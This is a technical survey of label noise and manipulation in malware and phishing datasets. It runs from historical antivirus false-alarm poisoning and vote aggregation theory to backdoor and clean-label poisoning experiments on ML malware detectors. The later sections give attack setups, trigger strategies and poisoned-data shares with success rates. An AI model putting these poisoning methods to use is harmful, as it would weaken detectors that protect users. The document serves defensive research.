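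Boris Sharov, chief executive of Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity in 2015 that his company had run a similar test more than three years earlier. He said Dr.Web sent slightly modified harmless files to antivirus testing laboratories and told them the files were clean. A laboratory quickly replied that seven products detected the files as malicious. A week later, half of the products were flagging the two files that Dr.Web was following.

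Dr.Web did not plant a false verdict, and Sharov said its engine never flagged the files, so the first seven detections cannot have come from Dr.Web. They may have been ordinary false alarms caused by the modifications. The increase over the following week could have come from copying, or from several vendors' automated systems wrongly flagging the files at different speeds.

The evidence is weaker than for Kaspersky's test because Sharov is the only source, and the article names neither the laboratory nor the products. He also had an interest in the conclusion, since he was arguing that companies that followed others had won more customers than Dr.Web had. Like ESET, he recommended that each vendor analyse files itself and test its detections against a large collection of known clean files. He admitted that no vendor can collect every clean file, so even careful companies will raise some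 false alarms.

### The altered files of 2012 and 2013

The files in those tests were useless, so false alarms on them harmed nobody. By 2012, someone had begun to exploit the same trust with programs that people needed.

Eugene Kaspersky (2015) wrote in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* that in November 2012 his company's products wrongly flagged the Steam games client, the Mail.ru game centre and QQ, a Chinese messaging program. By his account, the company's laboratory had received slightly altered copies of these programs through VirusTotal and other exchange channels for several months beforehand. Its systems classified several dozen of these files as malicious and stored them. Kaspersky's products then flagged ordinary updates to the real programs because they closely resembled the stored files.

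Microsoft described a larger incident in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013). On 7 March 2013, it issued three wrong detections, which affected a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility. The errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. Its investigation found that someone had "poisoned" its automated systems a day earlier with hundreds of specially prepared clean files. The paper also reports evidence of attacks on other vendors.

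Even a brief error of this kind can cause serious problems. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) notes that one customer's report of a false alarm can require substantial engineering work, and that false alarms sometimes cause data loss or make a system unavailable.

Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's antimalware research, later told Reuters that his team eventually found thousands of altered files. Avast found a large set of altered network drivers. AVG's former technology chief, Yuval Ben-Itzhak, described waves of bad samples about four times a year for roughly four years, the last of them in early 2013. These accounts come from competing companies, and Microsoft published its version two years before any newspaper accused a particular culprit. It is therefore well established that vendors received deliberately altered files.

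It is unclear who sent the files. Vendors met privately in October 2013, during the Virus Bulletin conference in Berlin, to compare what they knew. According to Eugene Kaspersky, they considered that the sender might be another antivirus company or a capable criminal group trying to adjust its malware to avoid detection. They reached no conclusion. Avast's chief operating officer, Ondrej Vlcek, suspected well-equipped malware writers who wanted some fun at the industry's expense. Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit, because the weakness they needed to fix was that the industry's systems "were based on trust".

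These incidents resemble clean-label poisoning because the vendors' own systems supplied the labels, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether the detection databases and automated systems involved included a trained model. The damage also went beyond the files the sender supplied. If a system had already issued a detection that also matched the genuine program, correcting the label on the altered file would not have been enough.

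### The allegation against Kaspersky

In August 2015 Reuters reported claims by two anonymous former Kaspersky employees that the company had secretly induced false alarms in competitors' products for more than ten years, most actively between 2009 and 2013. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets. They said Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks himself, partly to retaliate against smaller companies that he believed were copying his software. They also said the campaign intensified because the 2010 demonstration had changed little.

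Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied all of the accusations, calling them "meritless and simply false". It described the 2010 test as a one-time experiment with harmless files and said it had itself been a victim in 2012. Two weeks later, Reuters asked the company about emails that anonymous sources had supplied. In a second statement, Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that the emails might not be genuine and that Reuters was taking supposed remarks out of context.

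The allegation remains unproven. The two sources said they belonged to the small group that knew of the operation, but they declined to describe any specific attack in detail. Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to Microsoft's printer incident. Microsoft, AVG and Avast, which had earlier confirmed the attacks, would not comment on the accusation. Sharov, a competitor of Kaspersky, told KrebsOnSecurity that he was not convinced and questioned the timing, given the tension between Russia and the United States.

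For anyone who uses antivirus verdicts as labels, whether the weakness remains matters more than who exploited it. Reuters reported that security executives considered false alarms much less of a problem by 2015, partly because vendors had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict and were spending more on finding mistakes. Ben-Itzhak said AVG stopped receiving bad samples after it installed filters for them and improved its engine. Kaspersky also said it had changed its algorithms. None of these statements came with published measurements, and fewer attacks would have had the same visible effect as better defences.

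### "VirusTotal Poisoning" in MITRE's catalogue

The best-known example in the machine-learning literature, the MITRE ATLAS case study "VirusTotal Poisoning", is also the least well documented. MITRE, an American research organisation, runs ATLAS as a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The case study credits the report to McAfee's Advanced Threat Research team, lists the actor as unknown and dates the incident only to 2020.

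According to the entry, McAfee noticed an unusual increase in reports of one ransomware family. Many of the samples had arrived on a popular sharing platform within a short time. They had identical compile times, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. McAfee concluded that someone had produced them by altering one original file. Several vendors classified the variants as members of the family, although many could not run. The entry is inconsistent about how many. According to its summary, the variants "would not always be executable", but according to a later passage, most failed to run.

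McAfee's observations make it plausible that someone mass-produced the samples, but no published evidence supports the further claim that the variants "poisoned the dataset" used by machine-learning models. The MITRE ATLAS entry does not name a model, give accuracy figures from before and after the uploads, or include an example of a legitimate file that a product wrongly blocked as a result. It lists no references, whereas the catalogue's entry on Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated in 2016, lists four. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a second catalogue, reproduces the description and credits McAfee but adds no evidence. Both entries rest on the same unpublished investigation, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

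The sender's purpose is also uncertain and could be poisoning or testing. Harley and Canto describe criminals who submit altered malware to see whether scanners still detect it, although careful ones use private services that do not share samples with vendors.

It is also unclear whether the labels were wrong. A broken variant of a ransomware program cannot encrypt files, so a builder who wants examples of working ransomware would reject it. An analyst tracing the origin of the code would still accept the family name, because the variant derives from that family. The entry therefore documents a surge of altered samples that several vendors labelled as ransomware, but it does not show that the surge harmed a model.

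### False "not spam" reports at Gmail

In email filtering, outside verdicts become training labels more directly. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explained how users' clicks on Gmail's "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons helped determine each sender's reputation and gave Google's filter examples from which to learn new rules.

The labels were incomplete even without an attack. Many users rarely clicked either button, and many hardly ever checked their spam folder for mistakes. If fewer than half of the recipients reported a new kind of spam, carelessly chosen training data could have included most of its messages as legitimate mail. Google used several heuristics to reduce this error when selecting examples. The filter's designers also defined spam as anything a user did not want, so two people could give the same bulk email opposite labels.

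Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". He counted at least four large-scale attempts to exploit user reports in this way between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. These groups supplied the wrong labels themselves, unlike the people who altered software for antivirus vendors.

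Bursztein's account establishes that attackers targeted the training labels on a large scale. Google was in a good position to see the reports, and he had no evident reason to invent attacks on his employer's product. But he did not publish the number of false reports, explain how Google attributed them to spammers, or say whether any attempt changed what the filter let through.

Bursztein recommended three defences:

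- Limit how much of the training data any small group of users or network addresses can supply, for example by giving each further report from the same user less weight.
- Before launch, run the new classifier beside the old one on the same traffic and investigate large differences.
- Keep a curated set of attacks and normal messages that every new classifier must handle correctly.

The curated set comes closest to a reference label, provided its builders do not fill it from the same user reports. The limit on each user's influence is less effective against someone who controls many accounts, and Taylor and colleagues had already observed spammers using programs to create thousands of them.

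False reports can also make harmless material look bad. According to Bursztein, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to damage the standing of CNN's app. He advised companies not to let feedback trigger penalties directly, but to check first whether it is authentic.

### Votes in PhishTank

PhishTank is a public database in which volunteers submit suspected phishing addresses and vote on one another's submissions. In *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, Moore and Clayton (2008) examined 200,908 addresses that users submitted between February and September 2007. Moore and Clayton were outside observers, unlike the vendors in the earlier cases.

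They found 881,511 votes from a small group of very active people and a large group who voted only a few times. The 25 moderators, less than 1% of the 3,798 participants, cast 74% of the votes. Participation followed a power law, a distribution in which a few members account for much of the total. For users who voted at least 30 times, Moore and Clayton estimated the share who voted more than *x* times as

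P(X > x) = (x / 30)^(−0.646).

With *x* = 3,000 this gives 100^(−0.646), or about 5%. Some of the top voters had voted more than 100,000 times.

Participation in PhishTank was so unequal that one corrupted heavy voter could affect a great many decisions. This weakens the usual argument for voting, which is that many honest users can outvote a malicious one. Moore and Clayton concluded that the imbalance left PhishTank open to large-scale voting fraud, but the wrong decisions they describe look like honest confusion.

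PhishTank hid the votes on an undecided address from users until they had cast their own, which made it harder for early opinions to influence later ones. Antivirus vendors on VirusTotal have no such safeguard. PhishTank's voters still made the same mistakes as one another. Moore and Clayton checked the records repeatedly and found 42 decisions that PhishTank later reversed. Users had wrongly declared a site to be phishing in 39 of them and had cleared a phishing site in the other three. The sites wrongly declared to be phishing included eBay, several banks and nine scams of another kind. Twelve of the 42 decisions had been unanimous.

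Moderators disagreed partly because they defined phishing differently. Some included websites that recruit people to launder stolen money, because the money came from phishing, and others did not. Inexperience also contributed. Other users voted down 44% of the submissions from people who had submitted only one address, compared with 1.2% of those from the most active submitters. Moore and Clayton suggested giving inexperienced users' votes less weight. That should reduce honest mistakes, but it would give more influence to a dishonest user who votes often. They also found that users with poor records tended to vote on the same addresses, so their errors were less likely to cancel out.

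Moore and Clayton also compared PhishTank with the list of a company that employed its own staff to check addresses. Over four weeks in 2007, 9,380 of PhishTank's submissions appeared on both lists. One contributor, an organisation that collects phishing reports, had supplied 63% of these to PhishTank, and Moore and Clayton inferred that it probably supplied the company as well. If so, a builder who treated an address's presence on both lists as two independent discoveries would often have counted one report twice.

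Chia and Knapskog (2012), in *Re-evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Web Security*, found similarly skewed participation in Web of Trust, a service where users rate websites. Web of Trust still identified bad domains more comprehensively than three automated services did.

### From cases to rates

These cases show that verdicts can be copied and manipulated, but not how often it happens. Estimating the frequency would also require knowing how many verdicts were not copied or manipulated, and how many manipulations went unnoticed. None of these reports includes both numbers. Google could count only the attempts it recognised. Security executives told Reuters that antivirus vendors faced a similar difficulty, because false alarms have many ordinary causes and companies often correct them after only a few customers have noticed.

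PhishTank's data come closest to providing a rate, because Moore and Clayton knew how many votes had been completed. They saw 42 reversals among 176,366 decided submissions, or about 0.02%. The share of decisions that were wrong could be much higher, because PhishTank reopened a decision only when someone disputed it, and then overwrote the old result without keeping a public record.

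## What voting can correct, in theory

A dataset builder can work out which kinds of error a vote would remove, even if they can't count the wrong verdicts. This depends mainly on whether the sources make their mistakes independently.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet analysed groups that choose between a right and a wrong answer by majority vote. His theorem has two premises, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Every voter must have the same chance of being right, which must be greater than one half. The voters must also be independent, so that learning that one is right does not change the odds for any other. If both premises hold, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

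Take five independent labellers who are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has probability

10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ = 0.942.

Three such labellers would produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time. Adding two more would correct a wrong majority in 6.1% of all cases and overturn a correct one in 1.5%, a net gain of 4.6 percentage points.

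Suppose four of the five labellers copy the fifth. The vote is then always unanimous, and it is right 80% of the time, the same as one labeller alone. If only two copy, the accuracy is still 80%, because the three identical votes always outnumber the other two.

Voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes if they rely on the same evidence, methods or assumptions, so keeping their votes secret doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. For example, two antivirus engines may query the same outside blacklist, or both may treat obfuscated code as suspicious.

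One repair is to require that votes be independent only within each kind of case, for example among obfuscated harmless programs. But the theorem then requires each voter to be competent, meaning right more often than not, on every kind of case, including the misleading ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension, because sorting the cases more finely makes independence more plausible but competence less plausible.

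Suppose 90% of the files in a collection are ordinary. Each engine labels ordinary files correctly 80% of the time and the rest correctly 30% of the time, and the engines err independently within each group.

| Engines voting | Right on ordinary files | Right on hard files | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 86.4% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 90% |

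More votes improve the overall score, but they make the labels on the hard files worse. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, under which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. It is reasonable to expect the same of antivirus votes, though this doesn't guarantee an improvement on every kind of file.

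### Thresholds and copied false alarms

Antivirus engines often miss new malware, so a majority rule can fail even when the engines' errors are independent. Suppose 70 independent engines each detect a new malicious file 20% of the time and raise a false alarm on 1% of clean files. A majority would almost never flag the malicious file. Requiring only five detections would catch it 99.9% of the time, because 14 engines flag it on average.

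The same threshold of five engines also removes nearly all false alarms. The probability that at least one engine flags a clean file is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 51%, so a threshold of one would mislabel about half of all clean files. A threshold of five would mislabel only about 0.07% of them. If the engines really were independent, combining weak detectors with a low threshold would produce very accurate labels.

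Copying changes the false-alarm rate much more than it changes how the reports look. Suppose 14 engines copy every verdict of a fifteenth. Whenever that engine raises a false alarm, the file gets at least 15 flags and passes a threshold of five or ten. This happens on 1% of clean files, about 14 times the rate for independent engines at a threshold of five. At a threshold of ten, the rate for independent engines is about two in a billion. Fourteen copiers is a large but plausible number, since up to 14 other companies flagged the harmless files in Kaspersky's 2010 test.

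A threshold of 16 would block only about 58% of these errors, because in the other 42% at least one of the remaining 55 engines also wrongly flags the file. It would also miss about two thirds of new malicious files, even if all 70 engines detected malware independently. Merging the 15 linked engines into one vote would work much better, if the builder knows which engines are linked.

### The effective number of votes

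Most real panels fall somewhere between full independence and full copying. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough measure of where. Suppose *n* sources are each right with probability *p*, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the variance of the share of sources that are right:

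*p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*.

For independent sources the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*. The correlated panel's share therefore varies as much as that of a smaller independent panel with

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

members, and *n*ₑ is the effective number of votes. With 70 engines and ρ = 0.3, it is 70 / 21.7, or about 3.2. Doubling the panel to 140 engines would raise it only to about 3.3. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who applied the formula to language models, points out that the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many sources join.

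The formula assumes that all sources are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. Antivirus engines do not fit that description well, because Zhu and colleagues found a few tight groups among many engines that belonged to none. An average correlation can hide this structure, as the panel of five labellers shows:

| Panel, each member right 80% of the time | Average ρ | Effective votes | Majority right |
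|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent labellers | 0 | 5 | 94.2% |
| Two labellers copy a third; two are independent | 0.3 | 2.3 | 80% |
| Four labellers copy the fifth | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| The panel with two copiers, after the builder drops them | 0 | 3 | 89.6% |

The panel with two copiers has 2.3 effective votes, yet its majority is no better than a single labeller, because the formula describes how much the average verdict varies, not how often a majority is right. The last row shows that dropping votes improves the label when the dependence comes from a few identifiable copies. When every pair of engines is moderately correlated, however, there are no obvious duplicates to drop.

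*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula applies to standardized errors, meaning errors rescaled to the same spread. So the formula gives the variance of the plain average only if the sources' error variances are equal.

The value 0.3 is an illustration, and estimating the real one requires reference labels. Agreement between verdicts is not enough, because two accurate engines often agree simply because both are right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore measures correlation separately among items with the same true answer. When all items were pooled, some models' judgments appeared much more correlated than others', but the difference disappeared once the calculation accounted for the true answer. For antivirus engines, the builder would need one estimate for malicious files and another for benign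 files.

### Estimating reliability without reference labels

If some sources are better than others, giving each an equal vote wastes information. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each source's error rates without knowing any of the true answers. Their model describes each source with a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that the source gives each verdict for each true answer. For a scanner, the matrix reduces to a detection rate and a false-alarm rate.

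A builder can fit the model to a set of scan reports in a loop:

1. Label every file provisionally, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each scanner's detection and false-alarm rates as if the provisional labels were true.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each file is malicious.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

This procedure is called expectation-maximization. Step 3 gives a flag more weight if the scanner rarely raises false alarms. Suppose scanner A detects 60% of malware with 1% false alarms, and scanner B detects 90% with 20% false alarms. A is 60 times as likely to flag a malicious file as a benign one (0.60 / 0.01), and B is one eighth as likely to pass a malicious file as a benign one (0.10 / 0.80). If half of all files are malicious and A flags a file that B passes, the odds that the file is malicious are 60 × 1/8, or 7.5 to 1,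 whereas a simple vote would be tied.

Dawid and Skene's method can work well when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators whose error rates depended on the true answer, as those of antivirus engines do. With three verdicts per item, the method recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for a majority vote.

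However, multiplying the odds requires annotators to err independently, as the simulated ones did. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) states the key assumption as independence given the true label. For example, once we know that a file is malicious, one scanner's verdict must carry no further information about another's. The loop has no outside check on this assumption. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) compares it to "a popularity contest for labels" because it infers each annotator's reliability from agreement with the others.

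#### Antivirus engines

Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues (2015), in *Better Malware Ground Truth*, adapted this kind of model to antivirus verdicts and tested it on 279,327 programs that first appeared on VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. The model predicted the labels more accurately than any rule of the form "at least *k* of *n* engines". They also trained a simpler weighting model, logistic regression, on labelled files. With only 100 of them, chosen at random, it caught 80% of the malware at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The best threshold rule caught 60% at the same rate.

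These gains are large, but they were measured against "future-derived" labels, which came from later information about the files. If that information consisted of later antivirus verdicts, an error that many engines shared and never corrected would have counted as a correct answer. The result is good evidence that weighting votes can help predict the eventual verdicts, but weaker evidence that it can help identify whether a file is malicious.

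Du, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth*, list four assumptions behind the unsupervised model:

- Each engine has one false-alarm rate for all benign files and one miss rate for all malicious files.
- The engines err independently.
- About half the files are malicious.
- The engines rarely raise false alarms but often miss malware.

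The model treats the last two as starting beliefs about the data, and its estimates can be badly wrong if those beliefs are false. Du and colleagues simulated engines with false-alarm and miss rates between 40% and 50%, on a set of files that was 20% malicious. With 35 engines, the model's estimate of the malicious share was off by about 80 percentage points. Real engines are seldom that bad, so this result applies more to unusual panels than to VirusTotal.

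Du and colleagues' own method drops the last two assumptions but keeps independence. They removed two engines that shared a vendor with another, then applied the method to 9.4 million files and the remaining 47 engines. They simulated independent verdicts from the estimated error rates and calculated that a majority of the 47 would be right with probability 1. They concluded that defenders should use as many engines as possible.

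That certainty comes from assuming that the engines err independently. Condorcet's theorem implies that 47 independent engines that are mostly right will nearly always outvote their own mistakes, but the calculation cannot reveal mistakes the engines share. Du and colleagues found that letting error rates vary from file to file had little effect, though the variation in that test was still independent between engines. They acknowledge that independence may not hold in practice.

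The same difficulty affects their estimates for individual engines. They put Kaspersky's false-alarm rate at 18.7% when all 47 engines voted and at 5.8% when only four popular ones did, and they treat the higher figure as the true one. But Kaspersky may have detected malware that most of the 47 missed, in which case the method counted correct detections as false alarms. Without reference labels, we cannot tell how many of the counted false alarms were real.

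#### How shared errors mislead the model

*Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system for building training sets from many imperfect sources, gives an extreme example. Five sources are independent and right 99% of the time. Another five always vote identically and are right 50% of the time. A model that treats all ten as independent rates the five identical sources as 100% accurate and the five independent ones as 50% accurate.

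The reversal happens because the model assumes that sources are independent given the truth, so sources that constantly agree must all be right. The copies never disagree with one another, while the good sources occasionally do, so the model rates the copies as more accurate. Judged against the copies, the good sources then appear to be right only half the time. A simple majority vote would have done far better here, because the five good sources usually agree, and the copies side with them half the time and tie with them in most other cases.

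Real panels are less extreme, but an engine that copies widely held verdicts can still get more weight than one that does its own analysis. Language models have the same problem, and Kohli found that Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a plain majority vote on one set of language models' verdicts.

Part of the remedy is to find the dependence between sources and include it in the model. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that predicts each source's output from the outputs of all the others, allowing for the unknown true label. If two sources still match more often than their accuracy explains, the method adds a link between them, and a penalty removes weak links. On real text-extraction tasks, modelling these links raised the F1 score by 1.5 points on average.

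Their guarantee requires, among other things, that the sources contain enough information to estimate the true labels better than chance. No method that uses only verdicts can avoid this requirement. If every engine flags a certain kind of harmless program, the verdicts are the same as they would be if the program were malicious.

#### ClarAVy and malware families

*ClarAVy* applies these ideas to the harder question of which family a malicious file belongs to. It first combines the votes of engines that give the same family name and are known to be connected by ownership, licensing or a sharing agreement, counting them as one. It then estimates each engine's reliability with a variant of Dawid and Skene's model.

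The original method would not fit in memory because its confusion matrices alone would take more than a terabyte for 50,000 families and 103 antivirus products. ClarAVy stores probabilities only for pairs of families that appear together in at least one report, since there is no evidence that engines confuse the others.

Its developers tested it on two collections whose labels did not come from antivirus products. On MOTIF it named the right family for 64.16% of files, compared with 60.00% when the same tool chose the most common name. On MalPedia the figures were 56.88% and 51.23%. Modelling reliability therefore raised accuracy by four to six percentage points, but more than a third of the labels in each collection were still wrong.

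Voting cannot correct much of the remaining error. In 18.64% of MOTIF's reports no engine gave the true family name, and in another 11.53% only one did. Even a perfect rule for choosing among the engines' answers could not exceed 81.36% accuracy here. ClarAVy's merging also covers only relationships its developers know about, and they say other causes of correlation are poorly understood.

Outside evidence can expose some of these errors without a full set of reference labels. *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation* groups files that almost certainly belong to one family, using technical similarities instead of antivirus verdicts. If a labeller assigns seven files in a group of ten to one family and three to another, at most seven of the ten labels can be right. After allowing for mistakes in the grouping, this gives an upper limit on the labeller's accuracy. The method cannot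 detect the error if a labeller gives all ten files the same wrong name.

### Learning from wrong labels

Some errors will survive any vote. Two classic results differ greatly on how much those errors harm a model trained on the labels, because they assume different sources of error.

Angluin and Laird (1988) studied learning from examples whose correct labels are randomly flipped with a fixed probability η, regardless of what each example contains. They proved that a learner can still find an accurate rule at any η below one half, given enough examples. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) notes that this noise model is equivalent to the simplest version of Dawid and Skene's model, in which one number describes a source's reliability.

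The reason is that random flips hurt every candidate rule, but they hurt the best one least. A rule that is wrong on a share *e* of examples disagrees with the flipped labels at a rate of

η + *e*(1 − 2η).

If 30% of labels are flipped at random, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of them, while a rule that is wrong on a tenth of examples disagrees with 34%. This gap is detectable with enough data. At 45% flips it shrinks to one point (45% against 46%), and at 50% it vanishes. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the fraction of labels flipped, so learning with 45% noise takes about a hundred times as many examples as learning from clean labels.

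This result requires that label flips be independent of one another and of the content, that the learner have a correct rule available to choose, and that the training examples come from the same mix as future ones. Finding the best rule may also take an impractical amount of computing. Antivirus errors often depend on the content. If the wrong labels fall mainly on obfuscated harmless programs, the rule that best fits the labels treats obfuscation as malicious, and more data from the same engines will only reinforce it.

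A majority vote of five independent labellers, each wrong 20% of the time, is wrong 5.8% of the time, which reduces the data a learner needs by a little more than half. This saving is useful, but the learner could also overcome those random errors without voting if it had more examples, and neither voting nor more data removes errors that the labellers share.

Kearns and Li (1993) considered the opposite extreme. With some probability β, an adversary replaces a training example with anything at all, choosing both its content and its label. The adversary knows the correct rule and the learning method. Kearns and Li proved that no method can then guarantee an error rate of at most ε unless

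β < ε / (1 + ε).

For a target error of 1%, the tolerable share is just under 1%. For a target of 10% it is about 9.1%.

The limit follows from a counting argument. If two candidate rules differ only on one kind of file, which makes up a share ε of all files, then honest examples of that kind make up (1 − β)ε of the training set and support the correct rule. When the adversary's examples, a share β of the training set, are equally numerous and support the other rule, the learner has no basis for choosing between the rules. Setting β = (1 − β)ε gives the limit above. If ε is 1%, about 99 malicious examples in a training set of 10,000 would cancel 99 honest ones.

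The bound concerns worst-case guarantees and doesn't predict how a particular detector will perform. It assumes an adversary with complete knowledge and free choice of labels, and a learner that must cope with every possible mix of files. A person who uploads files to a scanning service usually has much less control, because the engines assign the labels, the builder may discard the files, and the training set may contain many honest examples of the same kind.

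A share below the limit isn't necessarily safe, because the theorem establishes what no learner can withstand and doesn't guarantee that an ordinary learner will withstand anything less. The theorem also concerns the average error rate, which can be low even if every mistake falls where an attacker wants it.

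## Poisoning experiments on malware detectors

In experiments on malware detectors, the attacker usually has less power than in Kearns and Li's worst case. Researchers add poisoned examples to a training set, train a detector on it, and count how often it makes the mistakes the attacker wanted. Most of these experiments study backdoors, in which the detector learns to treat a hidden pattern, called the trigger, as a sign that a file is harmless. The detector then passes malware that carries the trigger but works normally on other files. In other experiments, the attacker uses no trigger and tries to make the detector misjudge one particular program.

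### Poisoned files with correct labels

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a security company that trains its detector on files from a crowdsourced feed. Anyone can submit files to the feed, but antivirus engines label them. In this clean-label poisoning attack, the attacker submits harmless files that carry a backdoor trigger, and the engines correctly label them benign.

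The main tests used 600,000 Windows files from the original EMBER dataset, half of them malicious. The dataset's strict threshold for labeling a file as malware did not protect against the poisoning, because the poisoned files really were benign.

The strongest attacker knew the model and the training data and could alter any feature the detector measured. With 6,000 poisoned files, or 1% of the training set, a LightGBM detector recognised fewer than 3% of the malicious files that carried the trigger, while the clean detector recognised all of them. With 0.25% of the training set poisoned, the detector recognised fewer than half under the best attack.

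A real attacker also has to keep the altered programs working. When Severi and colleagues accounted for this by allowing changes to only 17 of the 2,351 features, LightGBM still recognised 56% to 83% of the triggered malware at 1% poisoning, depending on the attacker's strategy. An attacker who also had no access to the model and saw only a fifth of the training data reduced recognition by about 11 percentage points at 1% poisoning and 40 points at 4%. Every attacker in the study knew which features the detector measured, but a company may keep that information secret.

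The attack also worked on other file types. On 10,000 PDFs, 1.5% poisoning reduced recognition of triggered malware to 21%. On about 129,000 Android apps, 2% poisoning reduced it to 43%.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, reasoned that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone's malware but their own, so they designed a backdoor meant to protect one chosen malware family and leave the detection of others unchanged. They tested it on a neural network trained on apps from a collection of 149,534 Android apps. The labels came from VirusTotal reports, with no flags meaning benign and four or more meaning malicious. The attacker could not change these labels and supplied only 0.1% of the training data, or about 100 apps.

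For ten chosen malware families, the backdoored detector let through between 74% and 98% of the triggered samples that a clean detector would have caught. With the same triggers, it also let through between 9% and 66% of malware from other families, so the effect was not always selective.

The main test gave the attacker the full training data and the detector's design. When the attacker had only a tenth of the data, success rates on three malware families ranged from 49% to 95%. The success rate stayed above 88% when the training set already contained about two thirds of the chosen family's samples, correctly labelled malicious. Old samples of a family therefore give limited protection against a backdoor for its new variants.

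Yang, Chen and colleagues also tested four defences. The strongest, MNTD, trains thousands of clean and backdoored models and learns to tell them apart. Its AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.919 against the stealthiest of Severi's backdoors but no more than 0.557 against the selective ones. The other three defences also failed against the selective backdoors.

### What control of the labels adds

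In *Lookin' Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors*, D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues (2023) compared attackers who control the labels with attackers who do not. They studied two convolutional neural networks, MalConv and AvastNet, which read a program's raw bytes instead of features chosen by people. They trained both networks on 500,000 Windows files and then poisoned an update containing about 32,000 malicious and 32,000 harmless files. The table gives each attacker's best result on 4,000 malicious files.

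| Attacker | Poisoned share | Triggered malware missed |
|---|---|---|
| None; ordinary update | 0 | AvastNet 1%, MalConv 4% |
| Controls the labels, simple trigger | 30% | AvastNet 90%, MalConv 91% |
| Does not control the labels, simple trigger | 5% | AvastNet 39.4% |
| Does not control the labels, simple trigger | 30% | MalConv 8.5% |
| Does not control the labels, knows the model completely | 0.1% | MalConv 100% |
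| Does not control the labels, knows the model's design and a fifth of the original training data | 3% | MalConv 38% |
| Does not control the labels, knows only the model's design | 9% | MalConv 32% |

With a simple trigger, attacks on MalConv almost always succeeded when the attacker controlled the labels and almost always failed otherwise. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the labels, because the attacker who controlled them planted malware marked as benign, while the other planted harmless files with correct labels. Even so, the gap is large enough to make label protection worthwhile.

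That protection is limited, because the attack behind the 100% result needed only 32 poisoned files and no control over the labels. The attacker did have to know the model's internal weights, which D'Onghia and colleagues suggest could be leaked or obtained by reverse-engineering the product. Without the weights, the same kind of attack did much worse and needed far more poisoned files. Protecting the labels therefore stops the easier attack but not this one, which becomes less reliable if the weights are also kept secret.

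In a clean-label attack, every poisoned file has the right label, so an expert who compared the labels with the files' behaviour would find no errors. To catch this kind of poisoning, a builder has to examine where the files came from and what unusual features they share.

### Attacks on the label source

In two later studies, the attacker causes wrong labels without controlling them directly. The attacker alters files so that antivirus engines misclassify them, and the builder then stores the engines' mistakes as labels. This gives the attacker much of what control of the labels would give, without access to the builder's records.

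#### AndroVenom

*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach, which it calls AndroVenom, on Android apps. The attacker can upload apps to VirusTotal and knows of parts of an app that common detectors do not read. A harmless change to those parts can affect the engines' verdicts without changing what the detector reads.

Researchers altered 160 harmless apps and uploaded them to VirusTotal. On average, 13 of 62 engines flagged each app, well above the thresholds of four, five and eight engines that dataset builders have used. As a control, the researchers submitted 20,284 apps repackaged without the alteration. No engine flagged any of them, which rules out repackaging as the cause. A higher threshold would help little, because many engines react to the same alteration.

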